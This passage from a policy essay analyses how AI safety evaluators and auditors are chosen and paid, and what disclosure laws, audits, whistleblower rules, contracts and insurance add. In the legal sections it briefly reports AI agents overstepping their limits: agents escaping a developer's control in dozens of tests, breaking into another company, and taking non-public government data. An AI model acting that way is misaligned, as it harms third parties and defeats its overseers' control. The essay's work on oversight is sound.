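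Alternatively, the certifier can announce only that a developer is certified, and charge just under 50. If the hospital assumes the worst about any developer without a certificate, every developer will pay. The certificate then gives the hospital no information, so the hospital values a certified developer at 50, the same as if there were no certifier. The certifier earns four times as much as before.

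In Lizzeri's model, if the worst products would do buyers more harm than good, the certifier screens them out but reveals nothing about the rest. The result looks like a minimum standard that every serious supplier meets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which is consistent with this pattern but also with other explanations.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that competition can inflate ratings if sellers choose which ones buyers see, even when every rating agency is honest. For example, suppose a developer deserves a score of 60, and each reviewer is equally likely to score it 10 too high or 10 too low. If the developer commissions two reviews and publishes the better one, its published score will average 65. If the errors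 are 30, the average rises to 75. Shopping therefore inflates scores most when quality is hard to judge, as it is with safety governance.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models credit rating agencies that may deliberately inflate ratings and investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation. Two competing agencies can also serve investors worse than one, because issuers of debt can shop between them. The paper proposes making issuers pay before they see the rating, and publishing every rating.

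Anthropic expects leading developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This would help buyers if every evaluator could publish its report, but if each developer could choose which reports to release, having more evaluators would make it easier to get a favorable one.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

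The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, but let each plant choose and pay its auditor.

The auditors' reports were often false. They showed 7% of plants breaking the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reports gave figures just under the limit.

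Working with the state's regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other technical teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
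- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives caused the false reports, since the same people were capable of accurate work.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

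Central payment would probably be the easiest part to copy for AI, since a fund can pay a model reviewer as easily as a pollution auditor. Back-checks would suit some of the work, because a second team could rerun a random sample of tests on a saved version of the model or mark some of the same transcripts again. Random assignment would be harder because there are few reviewers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Even fewer could judge how well a developer protects its models' weights.

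Some of Gujarat's conditions have no close equivalent in AI. The plants had to submit audits, and a regulator could punish them for what the audits showed. Two teams could measure the same chimney and compare their results with a legal limit. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a developer monitors its internal agents adequately, so a back-check would expose leniency less reliably. It would work best on questions of fact, such as whether a developer ran all the tests it described.

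### What changed after Enron?

Financial auditing offers evidence about a milder reform, in which companies still pay their auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning about AI assessors that depend on the companies they assess.

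The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. The act also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors, required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

The evidence for the consulting ban is mixed. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined whether companies that bought more services from their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often. It found no such link for the design of financial computer systems or internal auditing, two of the services that had worried regulators most, but it did find one for a broad group of other services.

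The evidence for inspections is stronger. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors who faced inspection by the American audit board, the PCAOB, with similar ones whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors who faced inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that clients might fail. Inspections haven't solved the problem, though. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits it examined, although it picked many of those audits because they were risky.

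It may therefore be tolerable for a company to pay its own auditor if management doesn't do the hiring and someone else checks the auditor's work, but no comparable inspector checks the reviewers of AI developers.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find faults and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such reviews.

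Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but Accenture could afford to lose this income. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern, because a report that frightened customers away from Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025, the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). They also sell a joint cybersecurity product. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

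Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it would lose only part of its AI business if Anthropic left. But Accenture also benefits from companies' confidence in AI generally, so it might hesitate to publish a finding that cast doubt on every developer.

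On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives its minimum conditions:

- Leading AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

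The letter also asks for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. It had more than 200 signatories by October. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. The ban on rewards that depend on findings is important but hard to enforce, because a developer can decline to renew a contract without saying why.

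Anthropic defends direct payment for now because it says the work is too important and urgent to wait for a settled funding system, but it says money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the company had proposed such funding in June. The partnership isn't exclusive, so other evaluators may be able to check or contradict Accenture.

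Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm understands how businesses use AI. This knowledge is valuable, and a research nonprofit might lack it. But Accenture gained some of it by selling services built on Claude, so Anthropic would have trouble finding a firm with the same knowledge and no conflict of interest.

A reviewer with such ties needs secure publication rights, and Faculty's appear weak. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms while they learn how its models work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In October, Anthropic described three tiers of evaluators:

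| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR was in the highest tier and SecureBio in the lowest. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage and had more limited access and publication rights than METR's. The reviewer with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic therefore had less freedom to publish than one that takes no payment.

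### Does refusing payment make a reviewer independent?

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot at OpenAI. But developers give METR access to models and free computing credits, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its equipment. METR has acknowledged that working with unreleased models and getting free use of products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

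Access may matter more to these organisations than money. A nonprofit can replace a developer's fee with donations, but only the developer can let it study an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

One precaution under discussion would make evaluators more dependent on developers. To keep secrets from reaching competitors, an evaluator embedded at one developer might have to agree not to work at another at the same time. If it then lost access to that developer, it might have to stop its embedded work altogether, whereas an evaluator working with four developers could continue at the other three.

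METR's record is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After reading the report and some non-public material, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. Anthropic still gave METR its broadest access five months later, so in this case a reviewer kept its role after openly criticizing the developer's report.

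METR's control over what it publishes has varied between projects. The companies in its first Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the main publication. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with such employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

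Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may still own shares in a former employer or hope for a job at a company they assess. Studies of credit rating analysts give mixed evidence on whether the hope of a job biases assessments. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because they were trying to show future employers their skill.

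A ban on moving between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the people who know how to do evaluations. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths during their careers. It would be more practical to make reviewers sell their shares and to keep them off reviews of recent employers.

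A developer might also buy the reviewer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests its leaders wanted something besides money. Still, the owners of any review firm could earn far more from such a sale than from fees, and the letter's ban on ownership by developers would apply only after the sale.

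### Who else could choose and pay?

Several arrangements would reduce a developer's control over its reviewers, or at least make that control visible. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published one of them, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. The others are mostly proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
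| AEF-1 conditions | Usually the developer | The developer or the reviewer's donors | It reveals conflicts without removing them |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Developers can stop contributing |
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified reviewers | A fund or a government | There are few qualified reviewers |
| Payment by buyers | The buyers | The buyers | Each buyer would rather let others pay |
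| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | The developer can pick the most lenient |

Reviewers who adopt AEF-1 answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, for example, disclosed how little time it had to test OpenAI's Astra model. Such disclosures help a hospital decide how much weight to give a report, but readers may still trust a reviewer with a conflict of interest too much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators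 allowed for this, but not enough.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would set qualifications, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to another developer after a set period. A developer could then no longer dismiss a critical assessor by ending the contract. But if the fund were voluntary, developers could jointly threaten to leave, so the nonprofit might become cautious about offending them.

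Koivula and Tlaie base their model on the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began when business owners formed an association after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast-implant case, is one of these bodies. An organisation that began as an independent inspector won't necessarily inspect carefully once the companies it inspects are paying it.

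The history of bond ratings suggests that reviewers would be stricter if buyers paid them. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the gap disappeared after it began charging issuers.

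Having buyers pay for reviews would be hard to arrange for AI, because once one hospital has paid for a review, others can benefit from it without paying. Hospitals could share the cost through a trade association, but they would have little reason to pay for reviews of harm to outsiders.

An insurer has a stronger reason to want an accurate assessment because it pays when things go wrong. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers that pass credible assessments. They accept that this would be difficult for global risks and would require laws making developers liable. A policy also has a maximum payout, so an insurer, like a developer with limited assets, has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

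*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, goes further and proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government could withdraw the licence of any whose clients did badly. Clark later helped found Anthropic, so he now has an interest in how such rules turn out.

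The proposal lets developers choose a lenient regulator and relies on governments to catch regulators that are too lenient. This could work for frequent failures, such as errors in medical advice, because a government could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients. It would work poorly for rare disasters. If a careless developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen each year, as assumed earlier, a bad regulator with four such clients would have an 81% chance of a year without a theft. The government would have to inspect the regulators' work directly, as the American board does with financial auditors.

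Combining these ideas would come closest to the Gujarat system. A fund could choose by lot from a list of qualified reviewers and pay them a fixed fee, while a second team checked a sample of their findings. But the reviewers would still need the developer to let them in, and under a voluntary scheme, a developer that disliked the reviewers chosen could refuse.

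## What does the law add when buyers cannot check?

A government can compel a developer to disclose facts or admit an auditor, punish false claims, and protect staff who report a breach. Contracts and insurance can shift some losses back to the developer. Most of the American rules are very new. In December 2026, California's disclosure law was in force, New York's and Illinois's were due to start in January 2027, and the first compulsory audits were more than a year away.

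### What must developers disclose?

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card.

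The duty to comply is the most useful part of the statute for a buyer. If the developer's statutory framework contains the earlier rule about outside tests for biological risk, a developer that skips the test breaks the law as well as its own policy. The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

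Under SB 53, the developer still writes its own rules. Its framework must address ten topics, including thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and internal use, but the law sets no minimum level of protection for any of them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The hospital would therefore learn that a rule had become weaker, but could not insist on the old one.

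Buyers also need to know which document is legally enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A false statement about that policy could still be illegal if it misled people about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, but openly departing from the policy would not mislead them in this way.

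Some of the most relevant information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly totals without naming companies, so the hospital could learn that incidents had happened but not whether its own supplier was involved.

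The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company by a developer's agents, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, would count if it caused injury or catastrophic damage. It could also count if the agents had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A careless developer could therefore have its weights stolen without having to report the theft to California, let alone to its customers.

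New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 generally follows both but adds a yearly audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must show | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
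|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A framework, a report on each new model, internal-use risks and incidents | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state sees the rest | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same framework and model reports, and incidents within 72 hours | The public, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
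| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, incidents within 72 hours, and a yearly audit from 2028 | The public, with redactions; the state's emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Technical documents; for the most capable models, also risk assessments, security and serious incidents | Firms that build on the model see some documents; the EU's AI Office can see the rest | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

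The description of New York's penalties comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendment, and that of Illinois's from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a hospital that relied on a false safety report couldn't sue under it, though it might have a claim for breach of contract or fraud.

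### What can a European firm demand?

The EU gives some buyers a direct right to documents. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The required information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its size and architecture, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

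A hospital that builds its own letter-drafting tool on a model could therefore ask for these documents. A hospital that only subscribes to a finished chatbot would have no such right under Article 53 and have to rely on the company that built the chatbot.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice makes this right easier to use. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documents, and developers that sign that chapter agree to answer reasonable requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal duty applies to all five companies, whether or not they signed.

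These documents help a firm use the model safely, but they don't cover how the developer guards the weights or who approved the release. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models describe such matters in a framework and a report on each model. They send these to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The buyer must therefore trust the AI Office to read the reports carefully and act on them. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

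### Compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large developers. From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

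This would give the hospital a regular outside check on whether its supplier follows its own rules, which it currently lacks. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes two precautions. The auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The first precaution would probably bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business.

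California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These bodies may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on their findings. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A clean audit might therefore help a developer defend itself if the hospital sued.

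A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also lists a ban on auditors seeking a job with the company during the audit. But Illinois's first audits could begin before California has approved any verifier, and a year before California's register has to exist.

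The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) have also promised outside assessments. They agreed to maintain internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord, which President Trump called "morally" binding, is a voluntary pledge with no legal penalty. It names no common auditor and no method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

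### Larger fines or better detection?

The earlier extension of Klein and Leffler's model can show how much these penalties matter. Suppose a developer caught being careless must pay a penalty *F* as well as losing its customers. The condition for careful supply becomes

p ≥ c_H + (r/q)(c_H − c_L) − rF

In the earlier example, careful governance cost $10 million more a year, and a 5% yearly chance of discovery meant a premium of $20 million. A $1 million penalty, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, reduces that premium by only $100,000 at the same 10% interest rate.

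An audit that raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% would reduce the premium from $20 million to $2 million. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore be much more valuable than its fines, as long as the auditor finds real faults and customers leave when they read about them. If customers don't care because the danger falls on outsiders, only the fine would deter the developer, and it would need to be at least $200 million, the yearly saving divided by the chance of discovery.

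Only the EU's maximum fine is on that scale. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission will impose fines near the maximum. American penalties can also add up if a court finds many violations.

### Protecting staff who report

An engineer who knows that her team skipped a test can reveal what an auditor might miss. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the statute. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

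If the employee sues, she must show that retaliation for a protected report probably contributed to what happened to her. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway, which is a demanding standard. Three people at OpenAI worked on safety and later lost their jobs, but those facts alone wouldn't be enough to win a case.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovered that a system card was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The listed recipients also don't include customers or journalists, so the hospital benefits only if the state or the developer acts on the report.

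Illinois's law requires an anonymous whistleblower channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 has similar requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's as going further. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to respond.

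### When a safety claim turns out to be false

A state can also use older laws against deception. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

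IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing does so. The nuisance claim matters to outsiders because it doesn't depend on anyone having bought the product. No court had ruled on either claim when the state filed the suit.

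California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers separately. Even so, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

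The case has already given buyers information. The complaint alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control in more than 80 tests, a count that came from the company. IBTimes UK cautions that not all of these were confirmed attacks on others. A hospital could hardly have obtained this figure by asking OpenAI. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

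The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In October, it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. Together, these records would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation.

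Deception law makes specific claims more believable because it penalizes lying about them. It can also discourage developers from making such claims, because a court can easily test a promise that "an outside team will spend ten days attacking every new model" but not "we take safety seriously." SB 53 makes specific claims harder to avoid by requiring a framework, but a developer can still word its framework cautiously.

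Investors have stronger rights than customers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly listed shares, such as Anthropic's, can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A listed company must also keep filing public reports, which customers can read for free.

A company can mislead investors by warning of a risk that has already materialised. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a case alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had presented privacy failures as a future risk when it already knew of one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. A similar case against an AI developer could expose internal records about a hidden incident. But securities law requires disclosure of what matters to investors,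 so a lapse that endangered many outsiders but cost the company little might not have to be disclosed.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can turn a published intention into a promise that the hospital itself can enforce. Developers' standard terms make few such promises. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone else's intellectual property. Neither guaranteed that the model's answers would be accurate, and both generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

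If a hospital pays a developer $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because the developer broke a safety promise, it could recover at most $100,000 under such a cap, or 2% of the loss. It would also have to prove the breach. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a higher cap is expensive for the developer and doesn't help the hospital find out whether the promise was broken.

A right to leave may be more useful than a right to damages. The hospital could ask for a clause letting it end a three-year contract without penalty if the developer weakens its safety framework, a published audit finds a serious breach, or the developer withdraws reviewers' access. The hospital can observe each of these events from outside. If many customers had such a clause, a bad audit would threaten much of the developer's future income, which is the threat that Klein and Leffler's argument relies on.

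Insurance can cover some of the losses that a contract leaves with the hospital, but ordinary policies may exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from the use or development of AI. In 2025, the insurance firm Armilla began offering a specialist policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, which the hospital can measure for itself.

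A developer's insurer may be able to verify the developer's governance better than the hospital can, because it can ask for internal records, require an inspection and refuse cover. The hospital's own insurer has no special access to the developer. Suppose the developer's insurer would pay out $500 million if a thief stole the model's weights. Using the earlier yearly chances of theft, 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one, its expected payout is $20 million a year higher for the careless developer. The insurer therefore has good reason to find out which kind it is insuring, and it can offer a large discount for care.

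Insurers don't always check customers closely before selling a policy. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly described its use of multi-factor authentication, which Travelers discovered only after a ransomware attack. Cancelling a policy punishes a false answer, but Travelers had relied on a form when it sold the policy, much as hospitals rely on security questionnaires.

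AI risk is harder to insure than ordinary cyber risk because insurers have few past losses to base prices on. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week. An insurer may respond by excluding the worst dangers from coverage, in which case its premiums don't reflect them.

### Are mandates premature?

In 2025, when AB 1405 was at an earlier stage, the trade group Business Software Alliance objected that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

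Thorough reviews can be expensive. The short outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. That sum is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but not for a nonprofit reviewer, which is one reason reviewers accept credits from the companies they examine. A law that made developers pay for the computing, without letting them choose how reviewers used it, would address both the expense and the reviewers' dependence on developers.

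Fixed costs favour large companies. If a full audit cost $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on it. The same audit would have cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026. The revenue thresholds protect smaller developers from the main duties, but developers just above the thresholds bear a much heavier burden relative to revenue than the largest developers. Buyers may also start to demand audits from developers below the thresholds.

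The worry about premature standards is more serious. If a law fixed particular tests now, developers might still be passing them years after the tests had stopped revealing anything. Illinois avoids this by having auditors check whether each developer follows the statute and its own framework. But a developer with vague rules will pass more easily. Publishing the audit reports could help, because readers could see which developers' rules were too vague for an auditor to judge.

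Developers also object to following different rules in each state. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set national requirements for risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Its duties would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in September, but Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a wider AI package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

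Under the discussion draft behind the bill, buyers might gain more frequent audits but lose state protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes audits by federally licensed verifiers twice a year for developers with revenue above $500 million, compared with once a year in Illinois. The draft would also have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, which critics argue would stop states from passing stronger safety rules. If Congress adopted the block without an equally strict audit, the hospital could lose Illinois's audit reports before any were written.
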